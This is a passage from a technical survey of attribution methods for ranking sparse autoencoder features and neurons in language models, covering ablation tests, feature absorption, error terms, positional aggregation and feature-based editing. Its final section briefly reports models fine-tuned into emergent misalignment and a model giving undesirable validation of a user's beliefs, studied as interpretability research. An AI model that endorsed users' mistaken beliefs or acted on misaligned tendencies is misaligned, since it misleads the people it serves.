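| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

"Recovery" is measured at the layer of the ablation, before later layers can respond, so a high figure means that the rest of the vector still points to the word, not that later layers repaired the damage. Removing one feature almost never erased the word in the two models with Llama Scope, but did so about a third of the time in Gemma 2.

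Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to the SAEs, but they ran Llama Scope only on Llama-type models, so differences between the models may also contribute. The comparison within Gemma-3-1B is cleaner because the model is the same, and the recovery rate is 90.8 percent with one set of SAEs and 68.4 percent with the other. The activation function does not seem to explain such gaps. JumpReLU features mattered more than TopK features in a controlled comparison on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, but BatchTopK features mattered more than Gemma Scope's JumpReLU features across matched words. Cho and colleagues suspect other training details and recommend repeating any ablation result when switching SAEs.

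### One concept split over several features

A wider SAE tends to replace one general feature with several narrow ones. In a Gemma Scope SAE for the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Only one of the two is active on any given word, so the split causes no problem on a single prompt, but averaging over prompts lowers each feature's score. If half of the words start with a capital, each feature's average score is about half what a single "starts with L" feature would get.

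Features that fire together can make a ranking misleading on a single prompt too. Suppose a concept raises the metric by 3 and six features each carry a sixth of it. Each scores 0.5, so an unrelated feature with a score of 1 ranks above all six. A narrower SAE for the same layer might have one feature for the concept, which would score 3 and rank first. The two rankings differ even though the model is the same and every score in both could be correct.

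*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind chatbot personas, found in a preliminary check that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be linked to, so the researchers used steering instead. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar result for readable units in a small model's feed-forward layer, where removing one unit changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats (the unit of natural log-probability). The paper attributes this to "redundancy, not irrelevance", because training had spread each concept over many units. It recommends removing the concept's direction from the vector, which deletes the concept from all the units at once.

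The encoder-free score of Dupre la Tour and Mossing can estimate the effect of such a removal with a baseline of zero, using the concept's direction in place of a decoder direction. The concept's direction could be the average of several similar decoder directions, or it could come from a linear probe trained to detect the concept.

### Absorbed features

Absorption can hide a cause completely. In a layer 3 Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on most words beginning with "s" but not on "short", where a narrower feature for that word fires instead. The narrow feature's decoder direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the general feature's is, but the narrow feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of that direction to the residual stream.

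They then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated the active features. The "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they deleted the "starts with S" component from its decoder direction before ablating the feature, the effect almost vanished. The model was therefore using its general representation of the first letter, which the SAE had included in a feature with a different label.

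An attribution ranking for this prompt would put the "short" feature at the top and give the "starts with S" feature a score of exactly zero. Both scores would be correct, but someone reading the labels would conclude that the model had memorized the spelling of this word.

Training produces absorption because it favours few active features. Since "short" always starts with "s", a "short" feature that also carries the "starts with s" direction can replace two features without losing accuracy. Chanin and colleagues proved this for a simple case and found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, so a bigger dictionary does not fix it. Their rate is probably an underestimate, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates.

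Two checks can reveal an absorbed feature. One is comparing the decoder direction of each top-ranked feature with a probe direction, or with the decoder directions of general features you expected to see. The other is computing the encoder-free score, which can be large for a general feature even though its activation is zero.

### Testing features as a group

All of these problems call for removing several features at once:

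1. Take about 50 features with the largest absolute scores, including any that rank high only with integrated gradients along the shared path.
2. Group features that have similar decoder directions, similar labels or a habit of firing together.
3. Add up the scores within each group, and rank the groups alongside the remaining single features.
4. Ablate each leading group jointly, and also ablate its members one at a time.
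5. Compare the joint effect with the sum of the single effects. If the joint effect is larger, the features can partly replace each other. If it is smaller, they partly depend on each other.
6. Ablate random groups of the same size as a control.

The joint ablation in step 4 is essential because summed scores can even have the wrong sign, as they did for Guo and colleagues' ten-feature sets on the Italian prompt.

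The random groups should resemble the real ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) drew its controls from features that fire about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones, and ablated each set at the last token of the prompt. Removing the chosen set lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. The paper concludes that the chosen sets contributed more than equally active features did.

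Grouping by similarity misses features that point in different directions but have the same effect, like Mueller's geography and politics detectors. Testing every pair would find them. With fifty features, that means 1,225 pairs, which is practical for one important prompt, but there are 19,600 triples. Mueller suggests a greedy search that repeatedly adds the feature that most increases the set's joint effect. Mueller also recommends raising the activations of inactive features, since this can reveal a sufficient cause that ablation misses.

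### What a large error-term score means

Some of the cause of the model's next token may lie outside the dictionary. The error term gets a single score for everything the dictionary missed, so a large score doesn't identify what is missing. If the error term scores 1 and the top feature scores 0.8, the error score could come from one missing feature or from twenty small ones. The dictionary may also have missed something important when the error score is near zero, because missing features with scores of 2 and −2 cancel.

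David, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, reports an attempt to explain individual predictions in full that produced incomplete explanations. David's group applied the method of Marks and colleagues to GPT-2 small, computing connections between features as well as scores. Given "Make America Great", the model assigned 95 percent probability to "Again", but the top feature before the output promoted capitalized transition words in general. The top feature matched the predicted token in only two of the five examples.

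Even in those two cases, tracing the connections backwards did not help. For both prompts, the strongest upstream features were two with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations, and the same features largely recurred. David concludes that SAEs trained separately on each layer cannot be combined into a full explanation, and that dictionaries spanning several layers probably can. Five prompts and hand-read labels are weak evidence for that, but the post does show that a list can contain suggestive features without explaining the prediction.

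*What is the functional role of SAE errors* is a preliminary study of how much the error terms can matter. It tested Gemma-2-2B on sentences like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". Performance was scaled so that the intact model scores 1 and the model with everything replaced by averages scores 0. Ablating only the residual stream's error terms at the last token, in all but the final two layers, cut performance to 0.13. Restoring the original activations of about 25 features in layer 18 or 19, with the error terms still ablated, raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85.

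Much of what the error terms carried in earlier layers therefore ended up, a few layers later, in features that the dictionary contains. The researchers suspect that the model builds some features gradually over several layers, and that an SAE captures only the finished version. Other explanations are possible, such as the SAEs never having learned some features. A reader suggested another, that deleting the error terms produces unnatural vectors that disrupt later layers. This does not fit well with the finding that copying error terms from a contrasting prompt pushed the model towards the other verb form, so the error terms seem to hold information about the prompt.

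Anyone who publishes a ranking with the error term near the top should call it incomplete. Repeating the ranking a few layers later can help, because the same information may appear there as ordinary features. A wider SAE usually leaves a smaller error but also causes more feature splitting and absorption.

### Ranking neurons instead

The model's own neurons have no error term, and ranking them takes no extra training. The usual objection is that too many neurons take part in any behaviour, as Marks and colleagues found on their grammar task. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier work counted the wrong neurons, the entries of a feed-forward layer's output vector. They instead use the activations inside the layer, just before its last matrix multiplication. The activation function acts on each activation separately, which encourages the model to give them separate roles.

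Their main test used Llama-3.1-8B and the grammar sentences of Marks and colleagues. For each of four sentence types, they scored neurons or features on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. A good set preserves the model's performance when everything outside it is replaced by its mean, and destroys that performance when the set itself is replaced. Using inner activations instead of outputs shrank the required set about a hundredfold. Neurons still did slightly worse than SAE features when scored with integrated gradients, but relevance patching closed that gap. Neurons also came close to the Gemma Scope SAEs on two Gemma 2 models. If anything, the comparison favoured the SAEs, because a whole error term counted as a single unit.

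Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Turning a group up or down changed the answer as expected for every group except "state". Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name the capital of another state. A single neuron in layer 23 could switch the model from naming the capital to naming the state on most of 50 such questions.

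Defenders of dictionaries have several answers. The sparsity comparison covers only subject-verb agreement, a simple behaviour tested on templated sentences, so it is weak evidence about open-ended text. A short list of neurons can also be hard to read. Arora and colleagues admit that their circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. On one sentence type, the highest-scoring neuron fires positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Neurons also have the problem of units that are always on. Twelve neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset, and the researchers removed them by hand.

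The argument for dictionaries in these answers is that they are easier to read, and the earlier tests of automatic descriptions by Cunningham and colleagues support this. That doesn't show that dictionaries give shorter or more accurate lists of causes, so a neuron ranking is a useful baseline. The backward pass that produces the feature scores can also save the gradients of the neurons in the layers it passes through, so ranking neurons takes little extra compute. If ablating the top 20 neurons changes the prediction as much as ablating the top 20 features, the dictionary is worth using only if its features are easier to understand.

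## Where rankings mislead across positions and later tokens

Each sparse feature or neuron gets a separate score at every token position. A ranking has to reduce those scores to one place on a list, which can hide a feature that mattered. A ranking for the next token alone can also miss features whose effect comes several tokens later.

### Adding up one feature's scores

Suppose we score three features on a 50-token prompt, excluding the first token. Feature A scores +2.0 on one token and −1.9 on a later one. Feature B scores +0.3 on a single token. Feature C scores +0.02 on each of 40 tokens.

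| Way of combining the scores | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | C, B, A |
| Mean over all 50 tokens | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.016 | C, B, A |
| Mean over the tokens where the feature is active | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.02 | B, A, C |
| Sum of absolute values | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | A, C, B |
| Largest absolute score at one position | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.02 | A, B, C |

A feature for people's names could behave like A in the sentence about John and Mary. It supplies the right answer on "Mary" and the wrong one on "John", so its two scores nearly cancel when the metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

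Removing A from the whole prompt would change the metric by only about 0.1, so the signed sum is useful for planning that edit. It is misleading as an explanation of what produced the answer, because A had the largest effect of the three at both of its positions.

Summing absolute values avoids the cancellation and is useful for making a shortlist, but the total doesn't estimate the effect of any edit. Summing this way also tends to rank features higher if they are active in many places. A feature that scores 0.02 or −0.02 at random on each of 300 tokens gets a total of 6.0, although removing it everywhere would typically change the metric by about 0.3.

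As prompts get longer, the mean over all tokens increasingly favours features that fire throughout the prompt. If the prompt grows to 500 tokens and C still fires on four words in five, C's mean stays at 0.016 while B's falls to 0.0006.

Ranking each feature at each position separately keeps A's two scores apart and shows where each effect arose. This is the best list to read first for a single prompt. Unlike the absolute sum, though, it can rank a feature like C too low, because C's contributions are small at each position even though they add up to more than B's.

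Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, scored the connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small on the name task. They ranked the connections by the sum of absolute scores, then again by summing the signed scores within each prompt first. The top 1 percent of the two lists differed by 17.1 percent. In a control that used one method on different subsets of the prompts, the lists differed by only 3.9 percent, so most of the disagreement came from cancellation rather than the sample. Ranking by the largest absolute score instead of the sum changed the top 1 percent by 17.5 percent, against 3.6 percent for the control. Most sparse features fire at only a few positions, which leaves less to cancel than in a connection used at every token, so the features most at risk are those that fire on many words.

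Taking the largest score can fail when the evidence is spread out. *OmniTrace* (2026) used attention weights, not gradients, to study which parts of a video a model draws on when it writes a sentence. One second of video covers hundreds of positions, each with a little weight. Tracing each written token to its most attended position did no better than chance at finding the seconds that people had marked as evidence (0.50 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Adding up the weights within each second raised the score to 0.60, which is still weak.

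Both results suggest using an intermediate unit, a stretch of tokens that play one role. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They add up scores within each span, then average each span's total over prompts. This works for prompts of unequal length, where averaging position by position makes no sense. On three tasks and two models, the method needed fewer connections to account for the same share of the model's behaviour than a method that ignored position. Spans that a language model proposed worked about as well as spans that people wrote. The same grouping works for sparse features, although scores of opposite sign can still cancel within a span.

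### Why late layers crowd the top

After the last layer, the model computes the next token's logits from the vector at the last position alone, so the metric's gradient is zero at every other position. One layer earlier, the other positions affect the logits only through what the final layer's attention heads copy from them. The further back the layer, the more positions share the influence, and in the early layers much of it lies on the words that carry the relevant information.

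Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the mention of the tower adds 3 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". In layer 5, six features on the word "Tower" might each contribute 0.5 of this. In layer 24, a single feature at "in" that promotes the word "Paris" might account for all of it and score 3. A list that mixes the layers ranks the "Paris" feature first and the landmark features well below it. Every score is correct, but the top feature only reflects the word the model is about to write, and the features that led the model to that word are further down the list. Scores in early layers also tend to be too low, as Marks and colleagues found, and a feature that acts by directing attention may score close to zero.

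*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measures how strongly importance concentrates on the last words of the input in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. The researchers slid a ten-word window along texts so that every word occupied each of the ten places in turn. For each layer, they computed a gradient-based score for each place, using a method related to integrated gradients. In the early layers, the last two words had about 30 to 40 percent of the importance, compared with 20 percent under an even spread. Their share rose steadily with depth until nearly all the importance lay on the final word. Scrambling the words hardly changed the profiles (correlations above 0.99). Almost any prompt would therefore produce a late-layer list full of features at the last position, so such a list reveals little about the particular prompt.

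Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They tested five Pythia models on a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and must continue with D. They scored connections between components with integrated gradients and looked at the five positions where the prompt differed from its contrasting version. Between 64 and 74 percent of the attribution lay at the position that predicts the answer.

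Three changes make the earlier features visible again. The first is to rank each layer separately, starting from a middle one, where Templeton and colleagues found steps like "California" and "Los Angeles Lakers". The second is to add a list that excludes the last position. The full list is still needed because the last position can also hold features that combined the evidence. The third is to use the activation of the top late feature as a new metric and rank earlier features by their attribution to it, as Mueller did for numbered lists.

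### Direct projection and gradient scores

To find out whether a feature merely restates the next token, compare its score with its direct projection, which counts only the route that skips every later layer. For a feature at the last position,

direct score = fᵢ(u · vᵢ) / n

where u is the target token's row of the unembedding matrix minus the rival's row, and n is the length by which the final normalization divides the vector. At any other position the direct score is zero, because nothing there reaches the output without an attention head to carry it. The gradient score fᵢ(g · vᵢ) also includes the routes through later attention and feed-forward blocks. If the "Paris" feature has a gradient score of 3.0 and a direct score of 2.8, it mostly writes the answer straight into the output. The landmark features have gradient scores of 0.5 and direct scores of 0, so all of their effect passes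 through later layers.

Research papers use "attribution" for both gradient-based scores and direct projections, which makes some results easy to misread. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that attribution does not predict causal importance in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. A reward model gives each of a chatbot's answers a single score during training. Its last step is a dot product between the final vector and a fixed direction, so Nadaf could split the reward exactly into one term for each of the 64 attention and feed-forward blocks. Each term is the block's output at the final token projected onto that direction, with no gradient involved. Nadaf then swapped each block's output over the whole sequence between a preferred and a rejected answer, and recorded the change in the reward.

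The rankings by projection and by patching disagreed almost completely. On pairs testing helpfulness, correctness and safety, the rank correlations between them were −0.445, −0.255 and −0.067 for Skywork, and −0.282, +0.125 and +0.075 for ArmoRM. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward blocks ranked highest by projection, with 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward. The first two feed-forward blocks ranked highest by patching, with 30.31 and 11.53, and the late blocks had effects near zero.

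Much of this follows from what the two methods measure. The projection leaves out a block's effects through later blocks, which make up nearly all of an early block's influence. It also covers one token, whereas the swap changed every token. Replacing the first block's output throughout an answer changes the input to all later layers, so a large effect is unsurprising.

Nadaf attributes the weak effects of the late blocks to redundancy, where parallel paths make up for a missing block. Redundancy can't fully explain the weak effect of the last feed-forward block, because no later block can compensate for it. A difference in baseline might explain it. If the last block adds about the same large amount to the reward for both answers, its projection is large, but swapping it changes almost nothing.

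The experiment used one pair of answers per category and model, so the exact correlations are unreliable, but it is still good evidence against treating a direct projection as a measure of causal effect. It doesn't test gradient scores, which include indirect effects and agreed with ablation much more closely in the comparisons with sparse features.

### Features that serve later tokens

Language models are trained to predict the next token, yet some of their features don't help predict it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes two ways training can produce such features. In pre-caching, training also shapes the vectors at earlier positions to help with later predictions, because attention heads at later positions read them. In circuit sharing, a computation that is useful at some positions also runs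 where it is useless, because the model applies the same weights at every position.

The researchers tested both routes on a small task. Each sequence began with ten random tokens, followed by ten drawn from whichever tokens had been most frequent so far. Tracking the most frequent token doesn't help predict the first ten, but ordinary models tracked it there anyway. When the researchers blocked both routes during training, simple probes recovered this feature from those positions much less well. Unblocking either route improved the probes. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching alone raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but barely affected grammatical features such as parts of speech.

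For a large model, retraining was too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues ablated features in Gemma-2-2B instead. They used a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features at layer 15. For each feature they took ready-made texts that activate it strongly, set it to zero at the token where it peaked, and measured how much the model's predictions changed over the tokens that followed. The measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. They then computed

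Q = (sum of the changes at later tokens) / (change at the next token)

With a window of ten tokens, Q is about 9 for a feature that affects each token equally and near 0 for one that affects only the immediate prediction.

Features with extreme Q values, high or low, had descriptions related to code or text structure more often than other features. Turning up the high-Q features also made the model write more code and punctuation. This makes sense for a feature like an open bracket, which has little effect on the next word but requires a closing bracket eventually. However, high-Q features contributed less than the others to a linear map trained to predict tokens up to five places ahead, so a high Q is not evidence of planning.

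The exact values of Q deserve some caution because a tiny effect on the next token makes the ratio huge. Also, in one of the paper's descriptions, the SAE's edited reconstruction replaces the original vector, which would delete the error term and add the same disturbance to every feature's figures.

A ranking by attribution to the next token misses features that mainly affect later tokens. A feature for an open bracket would score about zero for the word after the bracket but might top the ranking 30 tokens later, when the model closes it. Two backward passes separate the immediate and later effects, one from the log-probability of the next token and one from the summed log-probabilities of the ten after it. The later effects can still cancel in the sum if the feature makes some words more likely and others less likely. KL divergence can replace the log-probabilities only with real ablations,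 like those of Rofin and colleagues, because in the unedited run the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero for every feature.

### Answers of several tokens

When an answer is longer than one token, researchers must choose which token the ranking explains. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, average over the whole answer. They multiply each transcoder feature's activation in the prompt by the gradient of each answer token's mean-centered logit, then average the products over the answer's tokens. By linearity, this estimates the feature's effect on the answer's average logit.

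In an appendix, the researchers compared the 100 strongest features for different tokens of the same answer, using Qwen3-4B's answers to ambiguous trivia questions. Neighbouring tokens shared many of these features, but for tokens more than about ten places apart, the overlap was no greater than between two different answers to the same question. A ranking for the first token is therefore a poor guide to the ranking for the fifteenth, and the average hides these differences.

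The sources of the answer also changed. When recomputed to include the answer's own earlier tokens, the scores came mostly from the prompt at first and about equally from both by token 25. At token 30, the earlier answer tokens accounted for 55% of the total, which a list restricted to the prompt would leave out.

Averaging still picks out features that affect the answer's logit. Cho, Roh and Kim steered the ten features with the largest absolute averages and compared them with ten random ones. Turning the chosen features down by one unit of steering strength lowered the answer's average logit by 0.093, and turning them up raised it by 0.232. Features ranked by the first token, the last token or the first five tokens moved the logit in the same direction, but less.

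Averaging the logits of an answer's tokens gives every token equal weight, including those that were nearly certain. The summed log-probability instead weights each token's slope by one minus its probability. If the model gives the three tokens of "New York City" probabilities of 0.4, 0.99 and 0.999, the weights are 0.6, 0.01 and 0.001, so nearly all of the attribution comes from "New", where the model chose between cities. That choice is usually what people want explained when they ask why the model gave an answer, and attributing to the sum takes a single backward pass. Separate rankings for each token are better for long answers, where several decisions may depend on different features.

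All of these scores hold the answer fixed. If removing a feature would have changed the first token to "Los", its scores for "York" and "City" apply to an answer the model would no longer give. The only remedy is to ablate the feature and regenerate the answer.

### Text the model did not write

Attribution can be computed for any text, including a sentence that a user typed. Suppose a user writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and the model had given "Sydney" a probability of 0.02 and "Canberra" 0.9. When attributing the log-probability of "Sydney", the features that detected the question will probably have large negative scores, since they pushed the model towards "Canberra". Features for large Australian cities may have the largest positive scores. They made "Sydney" less surprising than "Melbourne" might have been, but they didn't cause the user to write it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing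 prefer the model's own completions for this reason.

Such a ranking is still useful for answering a different question, which is what the model expected and why. A direct way to study this is to attribute the logit of "Canberra", the model's preferred token, minus the logit of "Sydney".

The problem also occurs, in a milder form, in text the model wrote itself. Chatbots usually draw each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.02 gets written about one time in fifty. Features can explain why that token had a probability of 0.02 and not 0.0001, but not why it was drawn. Before interpreting a ranking, it is worth checking the explained token's probability and whether another token was more likely.

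### Lessons from time series

Researchers had already found this confusion between positions and features in other kinds of sequence. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built artificial data as a grid of 50 measurements at each of 50 time steps and placed the informative values in known cells. They trained recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers to classify the data, then tested whether saliency methods (gradient-based and other scoring methods) could find those cells.

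The attribution methods often found the right time steps but not the right measurements within them. If one measurement at a time step scored highly, nearly all the others at that step did too, whatever their values. When a convolutional network processed the same grid of measurements and time steps as an image, its attribution maps separated the informative cells from the others, so the failure depended on how the network handled time.

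Ismail and colleagues partly fixed this with a two-stage method. They masked a whole time step and measured how much the scores changed in total, then masked single measurements within the time steps that mattered, and multiplied the two results. For one network using plain gradients, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect method, from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. The method also took far more computation. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) later found that the scores for one moment could also change between overlapping windows of the same series.

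Sparse features form a grid of features by tokens, like the grid of measurements by time steps. All features at a position share one gradient vector g, so a token where g is ten times as long tends to give its active features scores about ten times as large. Features whose decoder directions are at right angles to g still score zero, which gives sparse features some protection that the raw measurements lacked. But a high correlation with ablation across all features and positions together could come partly from finding the right tokens. Computing the correlation separately within each position removes that possibility.

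Recent tests on language models mostly concern tokens. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second-order curvature to the scores of input tokens and does best on all five perturbation measures in its own paper. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that methods can spread their scores very differently from one generated token to the next, which distorts comparisons unless the test controls how much of the input remains. Both papers score tokens, so neither tests whether a method can distinguish two features at the same token, which the time-series methods failed to do.

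### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A feature has large scores at single positions but a small total | Scores of opposite sign cancel | Put the signed and absolute sums side by side, and ablate the feature at each position separately |
| A top feature has dozens of tiny scores and no large one | Small effects add up, or noise does | Ablate it everywhere at once and compare the effect with the signed sum |
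| The order changes with the length of the prompts | The ranking uses a mean over tokens | Sum within spans that play the same role, then average over prompts |
| The top features all sit at the last position, and their labels match the predicted word | Late layers restate the output | Compare each score with its direct projection, then rank a middle layer |
| Scrambled text gives the same distribution over positions | The pattern comes from the model's structure | Judge features against others at the same layer and position |
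| A feature that looks relevant scores about zero where it fires | It may serve later tokens | Ablate it there and record the change in each of the next ten predictions |
| The list for an answer's first token doesn't fit the rest | Different tokens depend on different features | Rank the tokens separately, including features on the earlier answer tokens |
| Large negative scores dominate | The model expected a different token | Look up the token's probability, and use the model's preferred token as the rival |
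| Almost every active feature at one word scores highly | The scores may have found the word but not the feature | Ablate several features at that word, including low-scoring ones, and compute the correlation there alone |

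## Using the ranking to choose features to edit

People often rank features because they want to change the model's behaviour. Suppressing a feature does nothing unless the feature is active, but steering can add a feature that was absent, so the two kinds of edit need different lists of features.

### Removing features from a classifier

Marks and colleagues gave an early example of suppression in 2024 with a method called SHIFT. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, it classified 61.9 percent of the biographies correctly overall and 24.4 percent in the worst of the four groups.

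To repair the classifier, the researchers scored features by their effect on the log-probability of the correct label, with a baseline of zero. Sixty-seven features scored above the cutoff. They read texts that activated each one, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 76.0 percent. Further training on the same misleading data raised it to 89.0 percent, close to the 91.9 percent of a classifier trained on balanced data.

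As a comparison, the researchers used balanced data to find the 55 features in the list that contributed most to predicting gender, and removed those instead. Accuracy in the worst group was then 62.9 percent, lower than when a person picked the features by reading. Removing 55 neurons chosen with the same balanced-data method gave 41.5 percent.

A later forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues that the task was too easy to show that sparse features are useful. Ten of the 55 features came from the SAE just after the embedding layer, where the model has barely processed the words. Removing only those ten gave 72.3 percent in the worst group, and removing only the other 45 gave 58.5 percent. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training texts, without using an SAE, gave 89.2 percent, although that classifier read an earlier layer. One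 commenter accepted the criticism but pointed out that deleting words requires knowing about the shortcut in advance, whereas a ranking can reveal a shortcut nobody had noticed.

### Masking an answer and swapping in another

Shu and colleagues' method, GradSAE, ranks features by their average activation times the gradient of the logits of the model's own answer. Their masking experiment on reading-comprehension questions also covered lists longer than the ten-feature lists compared in an earlier section.

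A second experiment tested whether the chosen features could produce a particular answer. Each passage in the dataset comes with several questions. The researchers zeroed the top features for one question and inserted the top features from another question about the same passage, keeping the strength they had for that other question. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model's output exactly matched the other question's answer. "Half" means half the number of active features, about 51.

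| Features edited | Answer survives masking, ranked by activation | Answer survives masking, ranked by GradSAE | Answer switches, ranked by activation | Answer switches, ranked by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8 | 80.5 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 91.8 | 51.2 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 85.5 | 39.5 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 75.4 | 37.8 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Half | 53.4 | 30.6 | 0.2 | 3.4 |

GradSAE was much better than the activation ranking at finding features that the answer depended on. Masking the lowest-ranked features left at least 98 percent of the answers intact. GradSAE's advantage was larger in later layers of the same model. Masking half the features at layer 20 left 73.8 percent of the answers intact with the activation ranking and 9.1 percent with GradSAE. At layer 31, the figures were 69.5 and 6.5 percent. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, masking ten features left 80.0 percent intact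 with the activation ranking and 58.1 percent with GradSAE.

The switching results are much weaker. The best setting produced the other answer only 8 percent of the time, and editing more than ten features lowered that rate. Shu and colleagues think that replacing many features damages the SAE's reconstruction, which the model then runs on. The two questions also share about half of their top features, so much of each swap changes little. The experiment shows that features can be necessary for an answer without being enough to produce a different one.

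### Features that respond and features that act

Arad and colleagues propose testing what a feature does to the output before using it for steering. They multiply its decoder direction by the unembedding matrix to get the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most directly, then compute two scores.

The input score is the fraction of the feature's top-activating tokens that are also among those 20. To compute the output score, the researchers run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature by ten times the activation of the strongest feature on that prompt. The score is the resulting increase in the probability of the best-ranked of the 20 tokens, with a small adjustment for its rank. This takes one forward pass per feature. The "primary" feature from the first section has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the hair feature has scores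 of 0 and 0.81.

The researchers sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Between about half and two thirds of the way through the layers, most features had low input and output scores. A low output score in a middle layer is weak evidence that a feature is unimportant, because the score measures only whether the feature promotes the words its decoder direction points to. A feature for California that leads to "Sacramento" through later layers could have a low output score and still be one of the features that most affect the answer.

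Steering worked better with features that had high output scores. The measure of success was how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in a short generated text. The average was about 0.5 or 0.6 for all sampled features and between 1.1 and 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular because the output score and the success measure use the same 20 tokens.

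AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. A language model rates each steered text on whether it contains the intended concept, is fluent, and follows the instruction. The scores below are for the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
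| The same rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a method that learns from labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain from filtering, but they are comparing their filtered results with AxBench's published ones. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They suspect the rest of the reported gain comes from different sampled instructions or from instability in the language model's ratings. The filtered average also seems to cover only the concepts whose feature passed the test, which would favour it over methods scored on every concept. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt still scored about twice as high as editing the filtered features.

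### Contrasting two completions of the same prompt

A bad completion depends on many features that a good one needs too, such as those for grammar and for the topic. Dupre la Tour and Mossing remove these by comparing completions. They find prompts to which a model sometimes responds badly and sometimes well, and sample one completion of each kind. They compute attribution scores for both and subtract. In the notation of the encoder-free score, feature i at one token of the prompt gets

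differenceᵢ = ((x − x̄) · vᵢ)((g₁ − g₂) · vᵢ)

where g₁ is the gradient of the bad completion's log-probability and g₂ that of the good one's. The activation vector x is the same in both cases because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. The difference is therefore an ordinary attribution score whose metric is the log-odds of one whole completion over the other. A feature that scores 0.8 for both completions drops to 0, and one that scores 0.4 for the bad completion and −0.1 for the good one gets 0.5. The researchers then average over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs.

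An earlier approach was to compare a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, shortlist the features whose activation had changed most, and steer with each one. This requires two closely related models and can miss the cause, because the features that changed most are not necessarily the ones that produced the behaviour. Ranking features by attribution requires only one model to make the shortlist. Shortlisting matters because testing each feature means sampling and grading many completions.

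The first case study used a model that the researchers had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The model had also become misaligned on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. The researchers used 35 pairs of completions to select the 100 features with the largest differences. Multiplying their decoder directions by the unembedding matrix linked many of these features to words like "outrage", "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral". The second case study used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, which the researchers call undesirable validation.

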